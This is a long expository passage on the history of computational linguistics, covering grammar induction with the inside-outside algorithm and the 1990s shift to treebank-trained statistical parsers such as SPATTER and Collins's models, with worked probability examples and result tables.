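With ten sentences, the merged grammar has the lower total, even though it also allows "camera watched guard". With forty, the pattern that cameras never watch anything is regular enough to justify a longer grammar. A distinction that matters only in rare sentences needs far more text to justify its own rules, so the long tail is a problem for this method too.

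Chen's program could not search every grammar, so it improved one grammar step by step. It started from a grammar that accepts any string and added a rule whenever that lowered the total. A new rule could join two neighbouring categories into a phrase, or create a category that covers either of two existing ones. Reparsing the whole text for every candidate rule would have taken too long, so the program estimated each rule's effect from the most probable parse of each sentence. A final stage readjusted the probabilities with the inside-outside algorithm, an older method that Chen also tested on its own.

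Chen compared the results with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it and has no grammar at all. Each method learned from 4,500 sentences and then had to predict 500 new ones. The figures are in bits per word, and lower is better:

| Source of the sentences | Grammar that generated them | Chen's program | n-gram model | Inside-outside alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial grammar | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
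| Grammar of frequent newspaper rules | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.61 | 4.64 |
| Real newspaper text, as parts of speech | – | 3.15 | 3.01 | 3.93 |

Chen's program predicted sentences better than the n-gram model when a context-free grammar had generated them. The n-gram model predicted real text better, even when about fifty parts of speech replaced the full vocabulary. Chen thought that to compete, a grammar would have to capture much more accurately which items tend to occur side by side. He measured only prediction, and did not test whether a linguist would recognize the induced phrases.

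### Re-estimating the probabilities of rules

The inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, keeps a grammar's rules fixed and adjusts their probabilities. Karim Lari and Steve Young used it in 1990 to infer grammars from raw text. They started with every possible rule over a fixed number of categories, gave the rules random probabilities, and relied on training to move the probabilities of useless rules towards zero.

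The algorithm works with two quantities for each category and each stretch of words in a sentence. The inside probability is the total probability of all the ways in which the category can produce those words. The outside probability is the total probability of all the ways to produce the rest of the sentence, with the category filling the gap. Their product, divided by the probability of the whole sentence, is the probability that the category spans those words in the parse. A similar calculation gives the expected number of times that each rule is used. The algorithm adds up these expected counts over all the training sentences and computes a new probability for every rule:

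new probability of A → B C = expected uses of A → B C ÷ expected uses of A

The algorithm then repeats the process with the new probabilities. No round can lower the probability of the training text, and the algorithm stops when the gains become negligible.

The toy grammar's sentence about the guard and the visitor can serve as the whole training text. At the start, the parse in which the guard has the camera gets 60% of the probability, so VP → VP PP has 0.6 expected uses. VP → V NP occurs once in either parse, which brings the expected uses of VP rules to 1.6, and the new probability of VP → VP PP is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. NP → NP PP has 0.4 expected uses and NP → Det N has three, so the new probability of NP → NP PP is 0.4/3.4, or about 0.118.

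| Round | VP → VP PP | NP → NP PP | Share of the parse in which the guard has the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.200 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.074 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.046 | 91% |

The share keeps rising towards 100%, although the sentence contains no evidence about who has the camera. The sentence has more noun phrases than verb phrases, so a single use of a noun-phrase rule is a smaller fraction of the total. With real text, many sentences pull the probabilities in different directions, but the parses that are probable now still supply most of the counts for the next round.

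This feedback can trap the algorithm in a local optimum, a grammar that no small change improves even though a better one exists. de Marcken (1995), in *Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar*, demonstrated this on 1,000 artificial sentences of three words each. The first word narrowed the choices for the second from eight to four, while the second gave little information about the third. A good grammar should therefore connect the first two words. In 12 of 20 runs, the algorithm ended with a worse grammar, which needed 2.648 bits per word, compared with 2.570 for the better one.

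De Marcken traced the failure to the first round. When all probabilities are nearly equal, a rule's count depends mostly on how many of the possible parses contain it, and the rules in the worse grammar happened to occur in more of them. Three categories would then have had to change their preferred rules at the same time to reach a better grammar.

### Three hundred starts

*Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora* (Carroll and Charniak, 1992) tested grammar induction on sentences from a known grammar. The researchers wrote a dependency grammar, in which every phrase is built around one word, such as a verb phrase around a verb. They used it to generate about 10,000 words of text, represented as parts of speech. A program then proposed rules that fit the sentences, estimated the rules' probabilities with the inside-outside algorithm, and deleted those that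 became improbable. It was given short sentences before long ones, as the researchers supposed children are.

They called the results "uniformly awful". In the original grammar, a pronoun phrase is just a pronoun. The program deleted that rule, and the most probable rule it learned instead made a pronoun phrase a pronoun followed by a verb phrase. Yet the learned grammar predicted words nearly as well as the correct one. On sentences of up to eight words, it needed 1.245 bits per word, compared with 1.220 for the correct grammar.

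Carroll and Charniak checked whether they had been unlucky by keeping the same set of rules and restarting the training from 300 random sets of probabilities. They got 300 different grammars, and none was correct. They counted two grammars as the same only if they had the same rules in the same order of probability for every category, so some of the 300 may have differed very little. But the correct grammar was available to every run and predicted the text better than the one they had found first. Interpretability researchers face a related difficulty when sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds produce different features for the same network.

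In a second experiment, Carroll and Charniak gave the program six restrictions on which phrases could occur inside which others. For example, a pronoun phrase could not contain a verb phrase, and an adjective phrase could not contain a noun phrase. With these restrictions, the program found the correct grammar by the time it had seen sentences of 15 words. The researchers suggested that a child might get similar hints from meaning, since a colour depends on the object that has it but not the reverse. However, they already knew the correct grammar when they chose the restrictions, and the text was far more regular than real English.

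### Good predictions from the wrong phrases

With real English, even a successful search can produce the wrong phrases. In *Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora*, Pereira and Schabes (1992) trained two grammars on 700 transcribed requests for air travel information, again reduced to parts of speech. Both grammars started with the same random probabilities for all 4,095 rules over 15 categories. They trained one on the part-of-speech sequences alone and the other on the same sequences with brackets that annotators had placed around phrases, without the phrases' names. When training the second grammar, the algorithm ignored any stretch of words that overlapped a bracketed phrase without containing it or fitting inside it.

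After 75 rounds, the two grammars predicted text almost equally well, at 2.95 bits per word for the one trained on raw text and 2.97 for the one trained on bracketed text. Pereira and Schabes then parsed 70 new sentences and counted the share of each grammar's phrases that did not cross a human bracket, which was 37.35% for the raw-text grammar and 90.36% for the bracketed one. The raw-text grammar's score showed no overall improvement during training, even though its predictions improved. In a sentence ending "to San Francisco", it grouped "to" with "San" and "Francisco" with the full stop. Grouping the last noun with the full stop helps prediction because sentences often end that way, but the two do not form a phrase.

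De Marcken explains the mismatch with the words "walking on ice". Linguists group "on" with "ice", partly because the two move together, as in "it is on ice that I walked". A simple probabilistic grammar gains from a phrase only if one of its words helps to predict the other. The average number of bits needed to encode the three words is

H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I

where H(V), H(P) and H(N) are the costs of the verb, preposition and noun separately, and I is the saving from the pair that the grammar groups together. A verb usually tells us more about the preposition after it than the preposition tells us about the noun. The cheapest grammar therefore groups "walking" with "on". The same thing happened in 1968, when a program by Donald Olivier tried to learn English words from text without spaces. It found real words such as "the", but also "edby", from phrases like "passed by".

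A richer model can remove this particular conflict. De Marcken gave each phrase the statistical properties of its main word, so "on ice" behaves like "on". A rule that combines "walking" with "on ice" can then use the link between the verb and the preposition, and the linguists' structure ties for the best score. But the inside-outside algorithm still has to find that structure, and it often failed to do so with the three-word sentences, where de Marcken was already using the richer model.

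Human-drawn brackets mark phrase boundaries that the word sequences alone leave open. Schabes, Roth and Osborne (1993) applied the bracketed method to newspaper sentences in *Parsing the Wall Street Journal with the Inside-Outside Algorithm*. They trained a grammar on only 1,042 sentences, and on test sentences of up to 15 words, 90.2% of its phrases crossed no human bracket. They also tested a baseline called right branching, which groups every word with everything that follows it, apart from the final punctuation. It scored 70% without any training, because English tends to put the long parts of a phrase last. On sentences of 20 to 30 words, the trained grammar's score fell to 71.5% and the baseline's to 50%, and the trained grammar parsed only 6.8% of the sentences without crossing any human bracket.

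Many researchers concluded that programs should learn from annotated sentences, as the treebank-trained parsers of the 1990s did. De Marcken found this reliance on annotators' brackets unsatisfying. A program can estimate rule probabilities from a fully annotated collection by counting, but the annotators have already done the most interesting part of the work.

### Unsupervised parsing after 2000

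A smaller group continued without annotation, and right branching became the baseline to beat. Dan Klein and Christopher Manning beat it in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction* (2002). In place of the usual rules, their model uses the parts of speech inside each stretch of a sentence and those immediately on either side, and learns which combinations are typical of phrases. "The visitor" and "the old camera" contain different sequences of parts of speech but occur in similar surroundings, which is the kind of evidence distributional analysis had used before Chomsky.

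Klein and Manning tested the model on newspaper sentences of at most ten words and scored it with F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found. The model reached about 72%, against 62% for right branching. *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (2004) added a second model that learns which word depends on which, and the combination reached about 78%. The highest possible score was about 88%, because the system always split a phrase into two parts, while annotators often use more. On its own, the dependency model linked 43% of words to the correct word, against 34% for a baseline that links each word to its neighbour. All these tests used short sentences with the parts of speech already supplied.

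Yoon Kim, Chris Dyer and Alexander Rush returned to PCFGs in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019), working from the words themselves. In an ordinary PCFG, each rule's probability is a separate number. In theirs, small neural networks calculate the probabilities from vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the categories and words, so adjusting one vector changes many rules together. They also let a rule's probability vary from sentence to sentence. Portelance, Reddy and O'Donnell (2024), in *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models*, explain that the model draws a random vector for each sentence, which influences all the rule probabilities in that sentence. Once the vector is fixed, the model is an ordinary PCFG. They regard this shared information as crucial to the model's success because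 it lets one part of the tree affect another.

Kim and colleagues reported an average F1 of 55% on newspaper sentences of all lengths, against about 40% for right branching. A PCFG of the same size without the neural networks scored below 35%. The scores are lower than Klein and Manning's because longer sentences are much harder to parse. Results still varied with the starting point, and the best run reached 60%.

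Later researchers raised the scores further. In *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2024), Behzad Shayegh and colleagues combined the trees of several unsupervised parsers, which tended to make different mistakes, and reached an F1 of about 70% on the same newspaper collection. In *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (2025), Junjie Chen, Xiangheng He and colleagues confirmed that the probability a grammar assigns to text is a weak guide to how accurately it parses. They instead trained PCFGs to maximize an estimate of how much of a sentence's meaning its phrases carry, and this change of objective raised F1 by nearly eight points on average across four languages.

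Information from outside the text also helps. Portelance and colleagues trained a compound PCFG on sentences paired with clip-art scenes, so it learned both sentence structure and how the sentences describe the pictures. Learning the two together produced better grammars than learning structure alone. This fits Carroll and Charniak's suggestion that meaning could supply some of the missing constraints.

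Large language models learn from raw text on a far greater scale, and Portelance and colleagues accept that these models acquire much of the structure of language without any built-in grammar, but they do not produce a list of rules. Some researchers have tried to extract parse trees from them, which makes grammar induction a form of interpretability. In *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models*, Momen (2024) judges that the extracted trees often match the reference trees too poorly to show that the models follow the linguistic theories behind those references. A poor match could mean that the model organizes sentences differently or that the extraction method missed the structure it uses, and comparison with human annotation cannot show which.

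## Treebanks and statistical parsers in the 1990s

While some researchers tried to learn grammars from raw text, a group at IBM kept the written grammar but used it only to define the possible parses of a sentence. Black and colleagues, who had found the leading parsers so inaccurate in 1990, split parsing into two tasks. In the linguistic task, a grammarian writes rules until the grammar allows the correct parse of nearly every sentence, even if it allows others too. In the statistical task, a model picks one of these parses, using probabilities estimated from a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have annotated with their parses. Within a few years, researchers were using treebanks to produce the grammar rules as well.

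### IBM's grammar of computer manuals

A team at the University of Lancaster annotated about 35,000 sentences from computer manuals for the project. The annotators marked only the phrases they were sure of, and a parse from the grammar counted as correct if it was consistent with those phrases. The grammarian could study about 25,000 of the sentences but never saw the test sentences, so a rule that fixed a known failure improved the test score only if it also worked on unseen sentences.

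The project began with an easy part of IBM's manuals. Before testing, it selected only sentences of 7 to 17 words in which every word was among the 3,000 most frequent. Those 3,000 words make up about 80% of the manuals' 40 million words of running text, but sentences containing no other words total only about 2 million words, or 5%.

The grammar consisted of about 700 rule templates, each standing for a family of rules that differed in features such as number. The grammarian always turned next to the most frequent construction that the grammar missed, even if another was more interesting in theory. Because the features could combine into a few billion categories, the group sorted the categories into about 13,000 classes and estimated probabilities for rules over these classes. It did this with the inside-outside algorithm, counting only parses consistent with the treebank. In a run over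 3,800 sentences, 440 of the templates produced about 60,000 different rules over classes.

Some classes recorded meaning as well as syntax. In "Enter the name of the system you want to connect to", the model without these classes parsed "you want to connect to" as modifying "name". With them, it correctly parsed the clause as modifying "system". Overall, these classes raised the share of sentences for which the model picked a correct parse only from 73% to 75%.

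By April 1992, a correct parse was among the candidates for 96% of 935 test sentences. That share had risen from 91% in January 1991 but had not improved since December 1991. The most probable parse was correct for 73% of the sentences, up from 58% over roughly the same period. Choosing at random would have done far worse, since a 12-word sentence had about 34 parses.

### Probabilities that depend on context

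A PCFG often ranks parses badly because it gives a rule the same probability in every context. Black, Jelinek and colleagues, in *Towards History-based Grammars*, kept IBM's grammar but replaced the PCFG with a model that takes context into account.

A program can build any parse one rule at a time, always applying the next rule to the leftmost category that it has not yet expanded. If it uses the rules r₁ to rₘ, the probability of the parse T together with the sentence S is

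P(T, S) = P(r₁ | h₁) × P(r₂ | h₂) × … × P(rₘ | hₘ)

where hᵢ is the history at step i, meaning everything the program has built so far. A PCFG ignores all of the history except the category that the rule rewrites. The history-based model also used information about the phrase that contains this category, including its syntactic and semantic type, the rule that produced it and two of its words.

Few detailed histories occur often enough for their counts to be reliable, so the group used a decision tree to combine similar ones. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Histories that reach the same endpoint share probabilities. The group built its tree from about 9,000 parsed sentences, which contained 240,000 uses of rules.

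On 760 test sentences, the PCFG picked a correct parse for 60% and the history-based model for 75%. A parse counted as correct only if both its phrase boundaries and labels matched the treebank. A simpler model that used head words but little other context reached 66%. Models with even more context did slightly worse than the main one, which the group attributed to a shortage of training sentences.

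Grammarians had usually adjusted the rules when a parser chose the wrong parse. Once a decision tree made that choice, the grammarian only had to ensure that the grammar allowed the correct parse. This coverage still limited accuracy. The grammar allowed a correct parse for 96% of the test sentences if only phrase boundaries had to match, and for 90% if the labels had to match too, so no statistical model choosing among its parses could have found a correctly labeled parse for the other 10%.

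### Parsing without a written grammar

The same laboratory then dropped the grammar, which removed the limit. In *Decision Tree Parsing using a Hidden Derivation Model*, Jelinek, Lafferty and colleagues let their model choose among all possible trees over a sentence. They argued that annotating sentences takes much less effort than writing a grammar, and that the annotations stay useful longer. They still wrote a few rules by hand to select the main word of each phrase, such as the rightmost noun of a noun phrase, but this took them less than an hour.

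David Magerman, a member of the group, described a parser of this kind called SPATTER in 1995. As Magerman, in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, explains, it treats a parse as a series of decisions and multiplies their probabilities:

P(T | S) = ∏ P(dᵢ | dᵢ₋₁, dᵢ₋₂, …, d₁, S)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the decisions that build the tree T for the sentence S, and each probability depends on the sentence and all earlier decisions. The parser works from the words upwards. For "the visitor", it tags "the" as a determiner, makes it the first part of a phrase, tags "visitor" as a noun, makes it the last part of the phrase, and labels the result a noun phrase. It uses separate decision trees for choosing a part of speech, connecting an item to the phrase above it, and labelling a phrase.

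Magerman illustrates such a tree with the word "bear". The first question is which word needs a part of speech. If it is "the", no more questions are needed. If it is "bear", the next question is about the previous word, and if that was a determiner, the tree might give a probability of 0.8 to noun and 0.2 to verb. The training program chooses the questions that best predict the annotators' decisions, whereas a grammarian would have had to decide which facts matter and how much.

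Magerman trained SPATTER on 30,800 sentences from the Lancaster treebank and compared it with IBM's grammar-based parser on 1,473 new ones. For 76% of the new sentences, SPATTER's parse had no phrase that crossed a phrase in the treebank, compared with 69% for the grammar-based parser. Magerman writes that IBM had spent ten years on its parser, while Jelinek and colleagues say the grammar took more than three years. By learning from a treebank, SPATTER outperformed a grammar that experts had spent years developing for this kind of text.

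The comparison does not show that the written rules reduced accuracy, because SPATTER also used far more context to choose a parse than the grammar-based parser's PCFG did. History-based statistics had already improved the choice of parse considerably in a parser that kept IBM's grammar, so they may account for much of SPATTER's advantage.

The crossing test is also lenient, because a parse can pass it by leaving out difficult phrases. Jelinek and colleagues used a stricter test, which required their parser to reproduce the annotator's tree and parts of speech exactly. The parser did so for 35% of 1,656 sentences. When two annotators parsed the same sentences, they produced identical trees only 52.5% of the time, so part of the parser's shortfall reflects disagreement about the right answer.

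Adapting SPATTER to a new kind of text did not require new rules. Magerman retrained it on about 40,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection from the University of Pennsylvania. The treebank also contains nursing notes and transcribed telephone conversations, according to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini. Parsers are usually scored on this treebank by precision, the share of the parser's phrases that are also in the annotated parse, and recall, the share of the annotated phrases that the parser finds.

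On 1,759 new sentences of up to 40 words, SPATTER reached 86% precision and 86% recall, or about 84% for each when phrase labels also had to match. The sentences averaged 22 words, and their vocabulary was unrestricted. In 45% of the sentences, at least one of its phrases crossed an annotated one.

### Rules copied from a treebank

Dropping written grammars did not mean dropping grammar rules. A tree-bank grammar, as Charniak (1996), in *Tree-Bank Grammars*, defines it, is a context-free grammar that a program copies from annotated parses. If an annotator has divided a noun phrase into a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, the program adds NP → NP PP to its list. The rule's probability is a simple ratio:

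probability of a rule = number of times it occurs ÷ number of times its left-hand category occurs

If 200 of the 1,000 noun phrases in a treebank consist of a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase, the rule NP → NP PP gets a probability of 0.2. No one needs to write the rule by hand or run the inside-outside algorithm.

Researchers generally believed that grammars taken from treebanks performed badly, but Charniak knew of no published test. His own grammar, taken from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, had almost 16,000 rules. *Evaluating two methods for Treebank grammar compaction* (Krotov, Hepple and colleagues, 1999) reports that it reached precision and recall of around 80% when labels did not have to match. Charniak believed this was the best result on that text for any parser that used only parts of speech and not the words themselves.

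Most of the rules were rare. Only about 6,800 of Charniak's occurred more than once, and when he removed the others, precision fell by less than half a point and recall stayed the same. Robert Gaizauskas had examined a similar grammar of about 17,500 rules in 1995. For each category, he kept the most frequent rules until they accounted for a chosen share of its uses:

| Share of uses to account for | Rules needed |
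|---|---|
| 70% | 112 |
| 80% | 240 |
| 90% | 872 |
| 95% | 2,144 |
| 100% | about 17,500 |

More than 15,000 rules therefore accounted for the remaining 5% of uses. Krotov, Hepple and colleagues, in *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar*, checked whether the list was nearly complete by adding the treebank's text a little at a time and counting the distinct rules. The number grew roughly as the square root of the amount of text and showed no sign of levelling off after more than a million words.

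The full collection has 49,208 sentences and yields 17,534 rules. If the square-root pattern held exactly, a new rule would still appear about once every five or six sentences at the end of the collection, and a second collection of the same size would add roughly 7,000 more.

Yet a grammar built from about 40,000 of these sentences failed to parse only one of 2,245 test sentences (0.04%), because a sentence whose correct parse needs a new rule can usually get some other parse from the old rules. At the rate of one new rule every five or six sentences, the grammar would be unable to produce the correct parse for up to about 18% of sentences. Such a sentence can still score well on precision and recall if most of its phrases are right.

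Krotov and colleagues considered three explanations for the growth: English may have no finite set of rules, the set may be much larger than a million words can reveal, or the annotators may have left some phrases unbracketed. They favoured the last. Missing brackets can turn a modest grammar into a huge number of flat rules. For example, an annotator who is unsure how to divide "the guard and the visitor" may mark it as a single flat phrase, which yields the rule NP → Det N and Det N. The rule NP → Det N, combined with NP → NP and NP, would produce the same phrase and apply more generally.

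To test this idea, they deleted every rule whose effect other rules could reproduce. Only 1,667 of the 17,534 rules remained, and this smaller grammar did stop growing as they added text. But it parsed poorly. In a version of the experiment that began with 6,517 rules, the deletions cut labelled precision from 77% to 19% and labelled recall from 74% to 32%.

Some of the flat rules were necessary for correct parses. The rule VP → V NP PP, for example, puts a verb, its object and a prepositional phrase side by side. The procedure deletes it because VP → V NP and NP → NP PP together cover the same sequence. But in "The guard watched the visitor with the camera", those two rules can attach "with the camera" only to "the visitor", so the grammar loses the parse in which the guard has the camera.

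These experiments support both sides of the earlier dispute over Sampson's noun phrases. A short list of rules was enough to generate the variety in the treebank, but the long list contained much of the information about which combinations are correct.

Krotov and colleagues also measured what happens without the rare rules. They removed all rules below a certain frequency and parsed the test sentences again:

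| Rules kept | Number of rules | Sentences with no parse | Precision, with labels | Recall, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,420 | 0.04% | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| Seen more than once | 6,517 | 0.2% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| Seen more than 5 times | 2,736 | 1.1% | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| Seen more than 20 times | 1,209 | 4.7% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Seen more than 100 times | 443 | 29.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |

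Accuracy barely changes when more than half the rules are removed. Even the smallest grammar has respectable accuracy, but it fails to parse almost three in ten sentences. Because accuracy is averaged only over the sentences a parser handles, it is a poor measure of what the parser has lost.

### Probabilities for particular words

Copying more rules does not help when the choice of parse depends on the words. If we add "owner" and "of" to the toy grammar's word list and parse "the guard watched the owner of the camera", the grammar assigns 60% probability to the parse in which "of the camera" modifies "watched" and 40% to the other, as in the earlier examples.

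A lexicalised grammar attaches a head word to each phrase and lets the probabilities depend on it. The head of "watched the owner" is "watched", and the head of "of the camera" is "of". Suppose a treebank gives these counts, which are invented for the example:

| Attachment | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An "of" phrase to a verb phrase headed by "watched" | 2 of 1,000 | 0.002 |
| An "of" phrase to a noun phrase headed by "owner" | 150 of 500 | 0.3 |
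| A "with" phrase to a verb phrase headed by "watched" | 60 of 1,000 | 0.06 |
| A "with" phrase to a noun phrase headed by "visitor" | 10 of 500 | 0.02 |

All the other factors are the same in both parses, so the parse in which the owner has the camera now gets 0.3/(0.3 + 0.002), or over 99%, of the probability. For "watched the visitor with the camera", the parse in which the guard has the camera gets 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

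Unfortunately, "with the beard" also gets 75% for the guard, because its head is "with" and the model doesn't use "beard" when it attaches the phrase. A model could use the verb, the preposition and the noun together, but "watched", "with" and "beard" may never occur in this combination in a million words. Each extra word makes the probabilities more specific but leaves fewer examples to estimate them from.

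Even limited statistics about individual words improved parsing a great deal. Charniak (1995), in *Parsing with Context-Free Grammars and Word Statistics*, added them to a PCFG and reduced crossing errors by 41%. The test covered only about 200 newspaper sentences, all made up of the 5,400 most common words in the training text.

*A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (1996), by Michael Collins, then at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a parser based on links between pairs of words. The parser reduces each simple noun phrase to its head and represents the rest of the parse as links from each word to the one it modifies. In "the guard watched the visitor with the camera", "guard" and "visitor" link to "watched", "camera" links to "with", and "with" could link to either "watched" or "visitor". For each possible link, the parser divides the number of times the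 two words were linked in the training sentences by the number of times they occurred in the same sentence.

The program also records the order of the two linked words, whether they are adjacent, and whether a verb or commas stand between them. Distance matters because most links are short. In the training text, 74% of linked words were neighbours (counting each simple noun phrase as one word), and 94% had no verb between them. The parser was at least as accurate as SPATTER on the same *Wall Street Journal* data and took less than 15 minutes to train on 40,000 sentences.

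Collins's next parser returned to grammar rules but broke them into smaller pieces. Collins, in *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*, builds each phrase outwards from its head. For the verb phrase "watched the visitor with the camera", in a flat analysis, the model

1. chooses a verb as the head of the phrase, given the head word "watched",
2. adds a noun phrase headed by "visitor" on the right,
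3. adds a prepositional phrase headed by "with" on the right,
4. chooses to stop on the right, and
5. chooses to stop on the left.

Each choice has its own probability, and the probability of the whole rule is their product. As long as each piece has occurred in the treebank, the model can combine the pieces into a rule that no annotator marked, so an endless list of flat rules is much less of a problem.

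Adding the pieces independently also causes errors. Because a verb such as "was" often has a subject, the model can assign a fairly high probability to "was" having two. Collins's improved version therefore chose the verb's frame first, then added exactly the phrases that the frame requires, plus any optional ones. It estimated the probabilities of frames from the treebank, using some hand-written rules to distinguish required phrases from optional ones.

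His parsers reached 88.1% precision and 87.5% recall on *Wall Street Journal* text, an average of 2.3 points higher than his 1996 parser. Kummerfeld and colleagues report that later parsers passed an F1 of 90% on the same test text, and then 92% with additional techniques.

### Smoothing

With counts alone, these models would be as brittle as a written grammar, because they would assign zero probability to any link that never occurred in the training sentences, such as "with" modifying "visitor". Smoothing prevents this by mixing a specific estimate with a more general one based on more examples.

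For a pair of words, Collins's 1996 parser backs off to cases in which one of the words is the same and the other is any word with the same part of speech. If even these are missing, it uses the parts of speech alone. Let n be the number of times that the two words occurred together, at a similar distance, in a training sentence. The estimate is

n/(n + 1) × specific estimate + 1/(n + 1) × general estimate

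Suppose the specific estimate for "with" and "visitor" is zero and the general one is 0.2:

| Times the words occurred together | Weight of the specific estimate | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

After one or three cases, the lack of a link could easily be chance, so the general estimate still gets a lot of weight. After 99 cases, the link looks very unlikely, but the model still gives it some probability.

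SPATTER smoothed its decision trees in a similar way. Magerman set aside about 10% of the training sentences and used them to decide how much weight to give the small group of cases at the end of a branch relative to the larger groups further up.

The 1997 parser applied the same principle to frames. When a verb had few examples, the model relied more on statistics for verbs in general. If the treebank never contained "help" with a bare verb phrase, as in "helped carry the camera", the frame could still get some probability from other verbs. The same gap in the Alvey lexicon would have left the sentence without a parse. Collins also replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times in training with a single "unknown" token, so that the parser could use the statistics of rare words for words that weren't in the training data.

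Collins's 1997 parser still restricted each known word to the parts of speech it had in the training data. If "camera" had occurred only as a noun, the parser could not treat it as a verb, even when the sentence clearly required one.

For the most part, though, performance now declined gradually. SPATTER returned a complete parse for every test sentence under 50 words. Its accuracy fell slowly up to a length of about 28 words, then faster and more erratically. When a hand-written grammar lacked a rule, it often returned nothing, which at least revealed the failure. A smoothed parser still returns a full tree, so its mistakes can go unnoticed unless someone checks the tree against an annotated parse.

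More annotation reduced the errors only slowly. When Jelinek and colleagues doubled the training set of an early version of their parser from 15,000 to 30,000 sentences, exact matches on sentences of up to 23 words rose from 34% to 38%. The scores discussed here come from text much like the training text, and accuracy fell on other kinds of writing. Average scores did not show which constructions the parsers still got wrong. Kummerfeld and colleagues point out that one misplaced phrase can be counted as several errors, so the error count is a poor guide to the number of separate mistakes.

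## Funding, shared tests and data as causes of the change

SPATTER outperformed IBM's grammar, which gave parsing researchers a reason to change their methods. That result does not explain why almost all of computational linguistics changed within about ten years, including areas where nobody had run such a comparison. Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were a decade later.

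The case that statistical methods won on merit rests largely on part-of-speech tagging, an easier task than parsing. In *Data-Intensive Experimental Linguistics*, Abney (2010) argues that statistics solved two problems that had frustrated the field for years. Hand-written rules for choosing between readings seemed to cause as many errors as they fixed, and systems built for one subject did not carry over to another. A standard illustration was the word "duck", which is a verb in "when he began flailing about, he made her duck" and probably a noun in "when he invited her to dinner, he made her duck". If a program needed facts about dinners just to label parts of speech, it could not be expected to handle ordinary text.

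In 1988 Kenneth Church and Steven DeRose separately reported labelling 95–99% of words correctly in unrestricted text. They used hidden Markov models, which speech recognition researchers already relied on. In its simplest form, such a model picks the sequence of labels that gives the highest product, over all the words, of

P(label | previous label) × P(word | label)

This model cannot distinguish the two "duck" sentences, because the last four words are the same in both and it keeps no record of the dinner. It did well because most words are much easier. Even so, if errors are independent, a 20-word sentence has a 36% chance of being entirely right at 95% accuracy per word, and an 82% chance at 99%.

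Abney writes that the result shocked the field, and that within a few years researchers were using probabilistic methods on nearly every problem in it. But he also says that researchers knew about probabilistic context-free grammars in the 1960s, so the models' merit alone cannot explain why the change came around 1990.

### Money, text and computers

American funding for machine translation and speech recognition collapsed in the late 1960s, largely because of John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the government to stop paying for machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit.

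*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the leader of IBM's speech group, describes how funding returned. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. All the groups worked on the same task with the same training and test material, and were scored automatically. Liberman thinks the main motive at first was to convince sceptics that there would be no more glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests showed gradual progress, which justified decades of stable funding even without a widely used application.

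*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) points out that artificial intelligence went through a severe funding slump from 1987 to 1993, which made researchers receptive to a more modest programme that offered dependable results.

Text was also becoming plentiful. In the early 1980s, researchers thought the Brown Corpus, a million words of varied American prose, was large. In 1993, Church and his colleague Robert Mercer wrote that many sites had hundreds of millions of words. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 because researchers could not get enough data that they were free to share (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*).

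DARPA, the Air Force and General Electric paid for the Penn Treebank, so text and funding were not independent causes. The contribution of faster computers is harder to isolate. Church and Liberman list limited computing power, scarce data and weak acceptance of evaluation among the obstacles of the 1990s, but do not estimate how much each mattered.

### What a common test rewards

In December 1988 about 50 people met in Wayne, Pennsylvania, to discuss how to evaluate language systems. Until then, research groups could often compare a system only with its own earlier versions. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (Palmer and Finin, 1990) distinguishes black-box evaluation, which checks only whether a system gives the right output, from glass-box evaluation, which examines how it works inside.

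A black-box test the following summer required systems to fill in database entries from messages. Palmer and Finin observed that a system that handled 60% of linguistic phenomena robustly could score higher than one that handled 80% under ideal conditions. They considered this appropriate because users care about the answer, not how the system finds it. This put grammars at a disadvantage if they covered many constructions but returned nothing when a sentence contained an unknown one.

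Common tests also need agreed answers. The workshop found that syntax was the most ready for evaluation and semantics, the study of meaning, was the least ready, because researchers could not agree on what a representation of meaning should contain. Interpretability researchers now have their own shared benchmarks, but these too can rank methods only on questions with agreed answers.

### Scoring a parser by its brackets

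Parsers had an agreed test by 1991. Black, Abney, Jelinek, Marcus and others proposed it at a DARPA workshop, and it became known as PARSEVAL. It treats a parse as a set of brackets, each enclosing a stretch of words, and compares the parser's brackets with an annotator's. To avoid penalising differences between theories, it first removes items such as punctuation, auxiliary verbs and brackets around single words. It usually reports the precision and recall used to score SPATTER and Collins's parsers, and the number of the parser's brackets that cross an annotated one. The original version ignored phrase labels, but many later users required them to match.

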